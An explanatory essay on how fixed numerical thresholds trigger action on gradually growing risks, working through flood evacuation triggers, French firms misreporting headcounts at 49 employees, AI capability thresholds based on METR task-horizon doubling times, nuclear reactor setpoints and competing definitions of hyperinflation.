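# Fixed numerical thresholds as triggers for action on continuously growing risks

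## What a numerical trigger is and how it can fail

A numerical trigger is a fixed value of a measured quantity at which an institution must take a stated action under a rule it has adopted. Governments, bank supervisors, aid agencies and AI companies use such triggers for risks that grow by degrees, with no natural point at which they become dangerous. Inflation, for example, doubles prices about every 53 days at 49 per cent a month and about every 51 days at 51 per cent. A household would struggle to tell the two rates apart, and nothing in the economy itself changes at 50 per cent. Yet only the higher rate counts as hyperinflation by the usual criterion, which the economist Phillip Cagan set at 50 per cent a month.

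Discussions of numerical thresholds often confuse four things: the underlying risk, the proxy, the danger point and the trigger level. For a town on a river, the underlying risk is some probability of some amount of harm from a flood. The town cannot measure this risk directly, so it watches a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk. Here the proxy is the height of the water at a gauge upstream. The *danger point* is the level at which serious harm begins or at which it is too late to prevent it. Suppose this is six metres on the gauge, when water comes over the levee. The *trigger level* is the value at which the stated action must follow, and the town's emergency plan orders an evacuation at four metres. The trigger level is below the danger point because clearing a town takes time. The size of the gap depends on how fast the river rises, how wrong the gauge may be, and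 the *response time*, which runs from the decision to act until the action takes effect.

An engineer can survey a levee to find the dangerous water level, but for many other risks nobody knows the danger point. People then start treating the trigger level as the danger point, as if a river with a 4-metre trigger were safe at 3.9 metres and disastrous at 4.1.

### Why institutions fix a number

Even when a risk grows smoothly, the response to it is usually a choice between distinct options, such as evacuating a town or staying put. Someone has to decide at what level of risk to switch from one to the other, and can do so in advance or on the day.

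Lawyers discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) defines a rule as a law whose detail lawmakers supply when they issue it, and a standard as one whose detail a court supplies later, when it judges what somebody has already done. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A rule is called a *bright-line rule* when its consequence follows from a number alone.

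Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between the two largely as a matter of costs. Rules typically cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply, because people have to predict how a court will interpret them and the court then has to decide what they require in each case. Predictability also favors rules, since people are more likely to comply when they can cheaply find out what a rule means for them. By this reasoning, rules are most worthwhile when many people often face the same question, as drivers do. For a danger that arises once in a generation, the cost of drafting a rule is spread over fewer uses, and the drafters have fewer past cases to learn from.

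The economists' case for fixed rules is about commitment. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that discretion can produce worse outcomes than a rule, because people act today on what they expect the authorities to do tomorrow. Until then, as Stanley Fischer observed in a 1988 review of the debate over monetary policy, discretion had seemed to dominate rules, because a central bank that was free to choose could always choose whatever a good rule would have prescribed. One of the paper's examples is a flood plain. Suppose it is best for society that nobody builds there, but that once houses are standing the government should pay for dams and levees. If the government promises never to build levees but keeps its freedom to decide later, nobody will believe it. People will build houses, expecting protection, and the government will then provide it. That decision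 is right once the houses exist, but the outcome is worse than an empty flood plain. A law against building there would have prevented it.

They worked the same logic through for inflation. In their model, unemployment *u* equals its natural rate *u\** plus a positive constant λ times the gap between expected inflation *xᵉ* and actual inflation *x*:

u = u\* + λ(xᵉ − x)

A policymaker can therefore push unemployment below *u\** only by producing more inflation than people expect. If people expected none, the policymaker would have a reason to produce some. People know this, so expected inflation rises until a further surprise would do more harm than good. At that point *xᵉ* equals *x* and unemployment is back at *u\**. A policymaker who had to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment without the inflation. Kydland and Prescott stressed that none of this requires policymakers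 to be stupid or evil. They preferred simple rules that the public can easily understand, so that any departure is obvious, and suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only two years after Congress passes them.

This argument applies only when someone's behaviour depends on the response they expect, as it does with house-builders and borrowers but not with a drought. Where the danger is a natural process, the case for fixing a number in advance rests more on the pressure officials face. Action burdens people now, and they will complain, while its benefit is a harm that never happens. Waiting one more day usually adds little risk, so an official who judges each day separately can reach the danger point without waiting ever having looked unreasonable. Setting a trigger level beforehand singles out one of those days as the day to act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*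 (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a related problem in companies, which have strong incentives to argue, once they have a risk estimate, that the estimated risk is acceptable. A limit the company wrote down earlier makes it harder to argue this, or to commission an estimate and then ignore it.

The standard objection to rules is that they misfire in cases their drafters did not foresee. Lawyers call such rules overinclusive when they cover conduct they have no reason to cover, and underinclusive when they miss conduct they should cover. A speed limit can catch a driver doing 105 on an empty motorway at noon and miss one doing 95 in thick fog. Similarly, a cracking dam would threaten the river town while the gauge still stood at two metres. The objection is strongest where the proxy is loose and past cases are few. Kydland and Prescott left some room for it, since they would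 make rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". But this exception gives up part of the rule's benefit, because somebody must then judge what counts as an emergency, under the same pressure as before. A middle course is to attach the number to a duty to decide, so that crossing it forces a review and a public answer, which preserves some judgement but gives up some commitment.

### Five ways a trigger can fail

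Suppose the river town had set its evacuation trigger at five metres, with the levee still at six. The river rises half a metre an hour, and clearing the town takes six hours. The alarm sounds below the danger point, as planned, but leaves only two hours to evacuate. This is a *late trigger*, one that fires when too little time remains for the action to work.

The opposite error is a *false alarm*, a trigger that fires and causes disruption when the danger is not near. If the trigger level is back at four metres and the water peaks at 4.2 metres before falling, the town has evacuated unnecessarily. Lowering the trigger level makes late triggers rarer but false alarms more common, and if the gauge is a poor guide to what the river will do next, no level eliminates both. False alarms are also hard to count when the action itself can prevent the harm, as restrictions on gatherings can in an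 epidemic. If no harm follows, the record looks much the same whether or not the action was necessary.

The relationship between a proxy and the risk can also change without anyone intending it, so that a fixed threshold no longer marks the same level of risk. Silt can raise the river bed, so that four metres at the gauge means less water than it used to. Or if developers pave the hills upstream, the river rises faster after rain, and the same reading might give two hours' warning instead of eight.

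A trigger can also fail because nobody acts when the threshold is crossed. For example, a flood gauge passes four metres, the threshold for evacuation, but the mayor asks for a second reading and then a meeting. A trigger leads to action only if someone has the duty, power and money to act on it.

The fifth failure is *gaming*, which means changing the measurement, or one's behaviour near the cutoff, to avoid the consequence without lowering the risk. Firms can do this, unlike rivers.

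### French firms with 49 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council (elected staff representatives) and a health and safety committee, share profits under a formal plan, and bear higher costs if it dismisses ten or more people together. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. In most countries the number of firms falls with size along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. France has more firms at 49 employees than this pattern implies and too few from 50 to about 58, after which the line resumes its old slope at a lower level. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size: 12 per cent remained at exactly 49 for two years running, against 4 per cent at 47 and 2 per cent at 52.

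They used the shape of the break to estimate the cost that would make firms behave this way, which was equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour for firms above the line. The loss to the economy depended on how far wages could fall to absorb that cost. It was 3.4 per cent of GDP in their baseline, where wages make only 70 per cent of the adjustment, and 1.3 per cent if wages adjust fully.

On this reading, the firms are actually smaller than they would otherwise be. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. Employers enter the staff count in French tax returns themselves, so they rebuilt it, using the same definition, from the payroll records that firms file for social security. Those records are much harder to falsify, and in them the spike at 49 disappeared. Just below the threshold, about half of firms declared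 fewer staff than their payroll showed; at 50, the share jumped to about 70 per cent. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one person, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought each declared count to 49.

Employers in France can safely under-report their size because the country counts staff in more than one way, as Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu explain in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022). The labour code uses full-time equivalents over many months, which nobody can compute without the details of every contract. The tax return uses a simple headcount that doesn't affect the tax due, so a false entry carries no real penalty. Yet this headcount is often the only figure that a trade union can look up. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rises from around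 25 to 60 per cent when the *declared* size passes 49. Kaplow's condition for a rule to guide conduct is that people can easily find out how it applies. The labour code's count does not meet that condition, and the declared headcount has in practice replaced it.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and thought it could not be a major factor. They pointed to the 2,190 inspectors the French state employed in 2009, and to signs that firms near the threshold were adjusting by using longer hours and investing more per worker. The investment evidence is weaker than it looks, because a firm that has 55 staff but declares 49 will appear to invest more per worker than it does. They also reported that their cost estimate held up when they switched to payroll data, because it depends more on the reduced number of firms above 50 than on the cluster at 49. The cost is therefore still in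 dispute, and it may well be lower than 3.4 per cent of GDP, a figure that assumes firms above the threshold comply. The cluster at 49 appears to result largely from misreporting.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart argued, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote a later wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Kydland and Prescott relied on a related argument by the economist Robert Lucas, that how people make decisions depends on the policy in force, so a new policy changes the patterns it was based on. The French headcount fits Goodhart's law. Employers understated the number to avoid a works council, so researchers could no longer rely on it to measure firm size. Insee, the national statistical office, judged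 the declared figure so poor that from 2008 it reprocessed the data and advised against using the original for statistics.

### Thresholds for AI models

In AI policy, "threshold" refers to three different things. A *compute threshold* is a cutoff on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵. A *capability threshold* is a stated ability of a model, such as giving effective help towards acquiring a biological weapon, at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. A *risk threshold* is a stated probability and severity of harm above which a risk is unacceptable. Aviation has long had risk thresholds. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it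 early, but it is a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk, since harm also depends on who uses a model and how well society has prepared. Risk is what matters, but in 2024 Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of it still highly unreliable, and a limit on estimated risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommended compute thresholds as a first filter for models that need closer scrutiny, capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk thresholds chiefly as a help in deciding where to set the capability thresholds.

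## How growth, delay and measurement error set the trigger level

The river town's four-metre trigger was a guess, and it is too high for a river that rises half a metre an hour. The water gains three metres during the six-hour evacuation, so with a six-metre levee the alarm has to sound at three metres. If the warden reads the gauge only once an hour, the water could pass three metres just after one reading and reach almost 3.5 by the next, so the trigger has to be 2.5 metres.

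The same reasoning works for a quantity that grows by doubling, except that each delay divides the trigger level instead of subtracting from it.

### A quantity that doubles

Suppose a quantity doubles every *T* months, so that after *t* months it is 2^(t/T) times its starting size. An institution tests it every *I* months, and its response takes *R* months to work. In the worst case, the quantity crosses the trigger level just after a test. By the next test, *I* months later, it has reached 2^(I/T) times the trigger level. The institution then acts, and while the response takes effect the quantity grows by a further factor of 2^(R/T). To keep the final value at or below the danger point, the institution needs

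trigger level = danger point × 2^(−(R + I)/T)

The fraction (R + I)/T is the number of doublings that can happen before the action works. If the response takes eight months, tests come every four months and the quantity doubles every four months, there is time for three doublings. The trigger level is then one eighth of the danger point.

An institution usually can't change the growth rate, but it can shorten the delays. If it tested monthly and prepared well enough to respond within two months, the risk would less than double during the combined delay, and the trigger level could rise to about 60 per cent of the danger point. A higher trigger level means fewer false alarms, so preparation is useful even in years when the trigger level is never reached.

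### How fast AI task lengths grow

The best-known growth figures for AI come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works on it.

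METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the horizon, depending on where the trend starts: about 196 days since 2019 (which METR rounds to seven months), 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, close to the 131-day figure. To compare the effects of these rates, suppose the danger point is a horizon of 160 hours, or four weeks of human work, with the same eight-month response and four-month test interval.

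| Doubling time | Trend measured from | Trigger level as a share of the danger point | Trigger level for a danger point of 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 | 1/3.3 | 49 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 | 1/6.9 | 23 hours |
| 4 months | rounded recent pace | 1/8 | 20 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 | 1/17 | 9 hours |

The choice of starting year alone changes the trigger level by a factor of five. In March 2026 METR's estimate for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was about 12 hours. At that level, only the 89-day trigger would have fired. The estimate is uncertain because few of METR's tasks are that long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains every trigger level in the table.

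The doubling times are also uncertain. For the trend since 2023, METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days, which puts the trigger level between about an eleventh and a fifth of the danger point. It gives no range for the 89-day figure. All these fits date from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but that models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI models, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A trigger based on coding tasks would therefore give a wrong estimate of how close a model was to a danger that depended on judgement.

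The growth rate may also change during the response itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes an investigation at Anthropic in which METR concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. If a four-month doubling time fell to two months halfway through the year between crossing the trigger and the response taking effect, that year would contain four and a half doublings instead of three. A safe trigger level would then be 1/23 of the danger point instead of 1/8. An institution that expects the growth rate to change should set its trigger using the number of doublings it expects during the delay, not the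 past average.

Naam makes the opposite case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work, and that at an 80 per cent success rate the length of research tasks that AI can do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If so, the doubling time is longer and the trigger level can be higher. But the doubling time depends on the success rate used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March, and 35 per cent of tasks twice as long by October. At those lower success rates, task length at least doubled in seven months. A risk that needs only occasional success, such as an attack that can be tried many times, would follow the faster trend.

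Doublings of task length also do not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking a human 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between length and difficulty was close to regular. The formula is therefore more reliable for long tasks than for short ones, at least within the lengths he could examine.

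### When the test reads low

If a test may show only half the true level, the institution has to halve the trigger level again, because an error of that size shortens the warning by as much as a delay of one doubling time. With an eight-month response and a four-month test interval, the trigger falls from 1/8 to 1/16 if the risk doubles every four months, from 1/3.3 to 1/6.6 if it doubles every seven months, and from 1/17 to 1/34 if it doubles every 89 days.

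For AI models, a factor of two is a reasonable but not generous allowance for measurement error. The upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, was 2.3 times its central estimate, and had been 4.4 times before METR added more long tasks. Revising the tasks also changed METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, so a trigger at three hours would have fired with no change in the model. The surrounding software had a smaller effect, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 94 minutes in one testing system and 78 in another on the same tasks.

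METR's estimates also depend on how long people take to complete the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR treats these times as exactly known, even where few people attempted a task or nobody finished it. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This leaves the level from which to count doublings uncertain, even though the number of doublings is fairly secure. A constant error matters when someone derives the danger point from real work and then watches for it on a benchmark. If the danger point came from the same test, the error would do no harm, because both numbers would be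 wrong by the same factor.

The error may also run the other way, with measurements overstating what models can do. Naam calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the danger lies in real research work, halving the trigger level to guard against underestimates would make the test worse, because it already greatly overestimates the length of task that models can complete.

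### What it costs to fire early

An institution that allows for the worst case at every step will often act when it didn't need to. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding how much unnecessary action to accept. If acting costs *C* whatever happens and averts a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*, doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average whenever *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. In the example in *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should take it when the forecast probability of the event is above 10 per cent.

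Suppose that evacuating the river town costs €2 million, which is 5 per cent of the €40 million loss it would avert if the flood came. On a day when the probability of a flood is 6 per cent, staying put costs €2.4 million on average, so the town should evacuate, even though no flood will follow on 94 out of 100 such days. A well-chosen trigger can therefore produce many false alarms even when the forecasts are sound. Triggers should be compared by their total cost, which the Australian weather research body CAWCR calculates by counting the cost of acting, *C*, for every alarm, true or false, and the avoidable loss, *L*, for every miss. Suppose that over twenty years a trigger at 2.5 metres produces three timely evacuations and twelve needless ones, which cost €30 million in total. Over the same period, a trigger at four metres produces two timely evacuations, three needless ones and one flood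 that catches people at home, which cost €50 million. The lower trigger is better because its total cost is lower, even though it produces four times as many false alarms.

*L* includes only the loss that acting averts. If a late evacuation averts only half as much loss, the ratio doubles to 10 per cent.

The calculation also changes if false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add the share of people who heed a warning. The best threshold in their model is still the cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, if that share is fixed, but it is higher if the share falls with every false alarm. For example, if *C*/*L* is 10 per cent and forecasts of every probability are equally common, as in their simplified case, a 10 per cent threshold with 60 per cent compliance gives an average cost of 25.7 per cent of the loss. Raising the threshold to 20 per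 cent would increase the cost slightly, to 26 per cent, if compliance stayed the same. But if rarer warnings raised compliance to 80 per cent, the cost would fall to 18 per cent.

### Repeated readings and switching off

Another way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several consecutive readings above the trigger level. If chance errors push one reading in ten above that level, and the errors are independent, they will push three in a row above it only once in a thousand. The protection is much weaker when readings share a fault, such as a set of tasks that is too easy and so overstates a model's ability every time.

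Requiring three consecutive readings above the trigger level, taken four months apart, raises the longest wait after a crossing from four months to twelve. With the eight-month response, the total delay can reach twenty months. At a four-month doubling time that is five doublings, so the trigger level has to fall from 1/8 to 1/32 of the danger point. A quantity that grew to a twentieth of the danger point and then stopped would set off the response at this lower level, but not under a single-reading trigger set at one eighth. Noisy readings can also prolong the wait, because a test that detects a true crossing 80 per cent of the time will do so three times in a row only about half the time.

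Repeating the test immediately after the first high reading requires a smaller reduction in the trigger level. METR says that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. Two extra runs of two weeks each would add about a month, which would lower the trigger level only from 1/8 to roughly 1/9.5.

An institution also has to decide when to stop. If it starts and stops at the same level, a quantity that hovers there will switch the action on and off repeatedly as the readings vary. Suppose waves move the reading on the river gauge by 20 centimetres. A town that evacuates at 2.5 metres and lets residents return at the same level could send them back and forth all night. It can avoid this by waiting until the gauge falls to two metres. The gap between the two levels should be wider than the usual error in the readings. A gap is also useful when the action itself holds the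 quantity down, because growth may resume as soon as the action stops, and starting again takes the full response time. However, a wider gap keeps burdensome measures in place for longer. Requiring more time below the threshold can serve the same purpose as setting a lower stopping level. Germany's 2021 rules on COVID-19 infections, for example, required more days below the limit to lift restrictions than days above it to impose them.

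### How engineers set a reactor trip

Nuclear engineers make these allowances explicitly. A reactor's protection system shuts it down, or "trips" it, when a measurement such as coolant pressure reaches a fixed value called the setpoint. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees how operators choose that value. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*, revised in 2021, describes an acceptable way to choose setpoints that protect two limits. The safety limit protects the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. The analytical limit is the value at which the accident analysis assumes a trip begins, and engineers choose it so that the plant stays within the safety limit.

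The gap between these two limits allows for the response time, because pressure keeps rising while the signal travels and the control rods drop. The setpoint is below the analytical limit to allow for instrument error. The NRC endorses an industry standard for this step, ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), which covers instrument uncertainty, environmental conditions and calibration.

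Suppose a reactor's safety limit is 190 bar and pressure can rise 15 bar after a trip begins. The analytical limit is then 175 bar. The sensor may be wrong by 2 bar, it may drift by 1 bar between calibrations, and heat during an accident may add an error of 2 bar. These errors total 5 bar, but they are unlikely to all be at their worst in the same direction at once, so engineers commonly combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a combined error of 3 bar and a setpoint of 172 bar. If the reactor normally runs at 155 bar, that leaves a margin of 17 bar to prevent needless trips.

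The method can be applied to a growing quantity by counting in doublings. On METR's 131-day trend, there are about 2.8 doublings in a year, and the error range could add as much as 0.6 more. A test that may show half the true level adds another doubling. Adding both allowances to the 2.8 doublings gives a trigger level of 1/21 of the danger point. Combining the allowances by root-sum-square, as engineers do, gives about 1/16. The 1/16 figure may be too high, because both errors come partly from the same set of tasks and so aren't fully independent.

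Many reactors also get the benefit of repeated readings without the delay, because they have four sensors for the same quantity and trip when any two pass the setpoint. One faulty sensor therefore cannot shut down the plant or prevent a shutdown. The NRC guidance covers maintenance as well as the original calculation, because a setpoint is reliable only if its assumption about instrument drift holds.

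### When nobody knows the danger point

When the danger point is a guess, planners can at best assign probabilities to several values. Suppose they think the danger point for AI task length is 40 hours with a probability of 10 per cent, 80 hours with 20 per cent, 160 hours with 40 per cent, 320 hours with 20 per cent, and 640 hours with 10 per cent. The median is 160 hours. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a twelve-month delay, so in the worst case a trigger level is late if the danger point is less than eight times as high.

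| Trigger level | Late if the danger point is below | Probability of a late trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 320 hours | 70% |
| 20 hours | 160 hours | 30% |
| 10 hours | 80 hours | 10% |
| 5 hours | 40 hours | 0% |

Planners who used only the middle value would set the trigger at 20 hours and accept, perhaps without noticing, a 30 per cent chance of being late. Each step down the table brings action forward by one doubling time, or four months, so the cost-loss rule applies to each step separately. Moving from 20 hours to 10 removes 20 percentage points of risk, and moving from 10 to 5 removes another 10. If acting four months earlier costs 5 per cent of the loss, both moves are worth making and the trigger belongs at 5 hours. At 15 per cent, only the first move is worth making and the trigger belongs at 10. At 25 per cent, neither is, and the trigger stays at 20. Uncertainty about the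 danger point therefore lowers the trigger level only when acting early costs little compared with the harm.

The trigger level depends mostly on the low end of the distribution of possible danger points, where planners usually have the least evidence. It also depends on how they combine expert opinions. If one expert is sure that the danger point is 40 hours and another that it is 640, averaging the two gives 340 hours and a trigger level of about 42, which is far too late if the first expert is right. Averaging their probabilities instead keeps a 50 per cent chance that the danger point is 40 hours, which would justify a trigger level of 5 hours if the response is cheap.

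Experience can narrow the distribution. If models passed 40 hours without a disaster, planners could rule out the lowest value, provided that any harm would have appeared promptly. But they would get this evidence only once models had reached 40 hours. If that had been the danger point, the institution would have needed to act at least eight months earlier.

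## The two numerical definitions of hyperinflation

Nobody knows the danger point for inflation either, and the two best-known cutoffs for hyperinflation are far apart. Economists usually use Cagan's 50 per cent a month. Accountants follow International Accounting Standard 29 (IAS 29), which treats a rough doubling of prices over three years, or less than 2 per cent a month, as one sign of hyperinflation. People argue far more about the accountants' cutoff because applying it can turn a company's reported profit into a loss, whereas economists use theirs as a label for research.

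### Cagan's criterion

In 1956 Phillip Cagan published a study of how much money people hold when they expect it to lose value. In ordinary times this depends on incomes and output as well as prices, and these influences are hard to separate. When prices multiply within months, changes in output are so small by comparison that a researcher can ignore them. Cagan needed a rule to identify such periods in Europe between 1920 and 1946. Under his rule, as restated in *The Modern Hyperinflation Cycle* (Saboin-García, 2018), a hyperinflation begins in the month in which prices rise by more than 50 per cent, and ends in the month before the monthly rise drops below 50 per cent and stays below for at least a year.

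At 50 per cent a month, an item that costs $1 would cost about $130 a year later (1.5¹² ≈ 130), an increase of about 12,900 per cent. The economist Michael Salemi, who gives this example, calls the threshold arbitrary. A single month above 50 per cent starts an episode, so a country can qualify without sustaining that pace for a year.

The end of an episode is harder to date. Suppose monthly inflation is 60 per cent in March and 20 per cent from April to December. In December nobody can say whether the hyperinflation is over. If the rate stays below 50 per cent until the following April, the episode ended in March of the first year. If it jumps to 55 per cent in January, the months at 20 per cent count as part of the episode. This delay didn't matter to Cagan, who was studying the past, but a government that used his rule to decide when to lift emergency measures would get its answer a year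 late.

The hyperinflation label also does not require anyone to act. No rule requires a country whose inflation passes 50 per cent a month to change its budget or currency, or requires lenders to help it. In the terms used here, Cagan's number is a cutoff but not a trigger level. Moving it would change only which episodes economists study.

### The list of episodes

Hanke and Krus (2012), in *World Hyperinflations*, used Cagan's cutoff to compile a table of every hyperinflation they could document, 56 in all. Earlier writers had measured inflation in many different ways, and Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted figures that others could compare and reproduce. Hanke and Bushnell (2016), in *Venezuela Enters the Record Book*, added a 57th episode and set out the conditions for including an episode in the table. The monthly inflation rate must be at least 50 per cent for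 at least 30 consecutive days, and other researchers must be able to replicate the estimate.

Hanke added the 30-day condition, which he describes in an article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, as a refinement of Cagan's rule that daily measurement had made possible. With daily data, the monthly rate on any date compares prices with those a month earlier. If a country's monthly rate first reaches 50 per cent on 3 November and is still at least that high on 3 December, its prices have risen by at least half in each of two successive months and are at least 2.25 times what they were in early October. The condition screens out brief jumps in the data but adds a month's delay.

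The table contains very different events. In Hungary, prices doubled every 15 hours in July 1946. Taiwan ranks last, with prices rising 50.8 per cent in February 1947, its only qualifying month. Six of the 57 episodes peaked below 60 per cent, so a slightly higher cutoff would have removed them. Thirteen episodes lasted a single month. Fourteen began in January 1992, when Russia and other former Soviet republics were freeing prices that the state had long held down.

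In a 2002 study summarised by Saboin-García, Stanley Fischer, Ratna Sahay and Carlos Végh treated many of these short episodes as one-off adjustments of the price level. They left out any that lasted less than two months and counted 13 countries with hyperinflation between 1984 and 1996. Including the short episodes raises the number of countries in the modern era to 25. Whether Peru had hyperinflation in 1988 depends on the period measured. Salemi calls the episode a near hyperinflation because prices rose by an average of about 30 per cent a month over the year, while Hanke and Krus list it as a hyperinflation because prices rose by 114 per cent in September alone.

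The choice of price data matters as well. Venezuela had no reliable official figures in 2016, so Hanke and Bushnell estimated inflation from the black-market price of the dollar:

inflation = (1 + US inflation) × (exchange rate now ÷ exchange rate a month ago) − 1

On 3 November 2016 a dollar cost 1,682 bolivars, about 55 per cent more than a month earlier. US prices had risen by 0.125 per cent over the month, so the implied monthly inflation rate in Venezuela was 55.3 per cent. The country entered the table on 3 December. Hanke later reported that the rate had stayed above 50 per cent for 42 days, until 14 December. Saboin-García, who takes his price figures from Venezuela's National Assembly, dates the hyperinflation from November 2017, a year later.

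The formula assumes that exchange rates and prices move together. In Germany in the early 1920s they did so almost one for one, but they can diverge over a few weeks because currency traders react to news faster than shops do. In *On Hyperinflation*, Hanke and Saade (2025) used parallel-market exchange rates to expand the table to 71 episodes. One of their additions is the CFA franc zone in Africa in 1994, with a peak of about 101 per cent a month. The zone's governments had halved the currency's value against the French franc that January. The formula counts a halving as inflation of 100 per cent, even if shop prices rise much less.

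### Whether the data show a natural break

Economists who study high inflation more broadly have used much lower cutoffs. In *Inflation Crises and Long-Run Growth*, Bruno and Easterly (1995) defined a high-inflation crisis as a period with inflation above 40 per cent a year. Fischer and his co-authors used 100 per cent a year for "very high" inflation, a category below hyperinflation. Reinhart and Rogoff used 500 per cent a year for modern hyperinflations, and Saboin-García adopted the same figure.

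| Cutoff | Used by | Equivalent monthly rate | Time for prices to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% over three years | IAS 29 (as one indicator) | 1.9% | 36 months |
| 40% a year | Bruno and Easterly | 2.8% | 25 months |
| 100% a year | Fischer, Sahay and Végh | 5.9% | 12 months |
| 500% a year | Reinhart and Rogoff; Saboin-García | 16% | 4.6 months |
| 50% a month | Cagan | 50% | 1.7 months |

If either threshold marked a natural break, inflation should behave differently above and below it. Saboin-García reproduces evidence on this that Fischer and his co-authors collected from market economies. They sorted each country's inflation in each year into bands, then recorded its band the following year.

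| Inflation this year | Lower band next year | Same band | Higher band | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 46.5% | 38.4% | 15.1% | 279 |
| 50–100% | 33.6% | 47.5% | 18.9% | 122 |
| 100–200% | 40.6% | 42.4% | 17.0% | 59 |
| 200–400% | 35.3% | 17.6% | 47.1% | 17 |
| Above 400% | 32.4% | 67.6% | none exists | 37 |

Saboin-García takes these figures as support for a threshold of 50 per cent a year, where the first phase of hyperinflation begins in his model. He writes that inflation falls or stays in the same band 84.9 per cent of the time when it is below 50 per cent, and that the probability drops to 33.6 per cent above it. But the second figure covers only the cases where inflation fell. Adding those where it stayed in the same band gives 81.1 per cent, so the probability hardly changes at 50 per cent, and it does not change at 100 per cent either.

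The only visible jump is at 200 per cent a year. Above that rate, inflation moved up a band in eight of 17 cases, but with so few cases the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 72 per cent. If the jump is real, it occurs at roughly 10 per cent a month, far below Cagan's cutoff.

The evidence on economic growth is no more precise. Bruno and Easterly found that growth falls sharply during crises with inflation above 40 per cent and recovers strongly afterwards, but they found no consistent relationship between inflation and growth below that level. This is good evidence that very high inflation goes with lost output, but it does not show that the damage starts at 40 per cent, because comparing all cases above and below a line could give a similar result if the line were at 30 or 60. In data from the 1950s and 1960s, the relationship seemed to turn negative at about 20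 per cent, though few countries had inflation that high. Saboin-García concedes that any definition of a hyperinflation episode keeps "some traces of arbitrariness".

### What the accounting rules require

Ordinary accounts assume that money keeps its value. If a shop buys stock for 100, prices rise by half, and it sells the stock for 150, its accounts show a profit of 50. But the shop needs the whole 150 to replace the stock, so if it pays out the "profit" it will have to shrink. EY's *Hyperinflationary economies* (2026) explains that high inflation also makes old purchase prices less meaningful and this year's accounts hard to compare with last year's. IAS 29 therefore requires firms in hyperinflationary economies to use a price index to restate their accounts in money of the same purchasing power.

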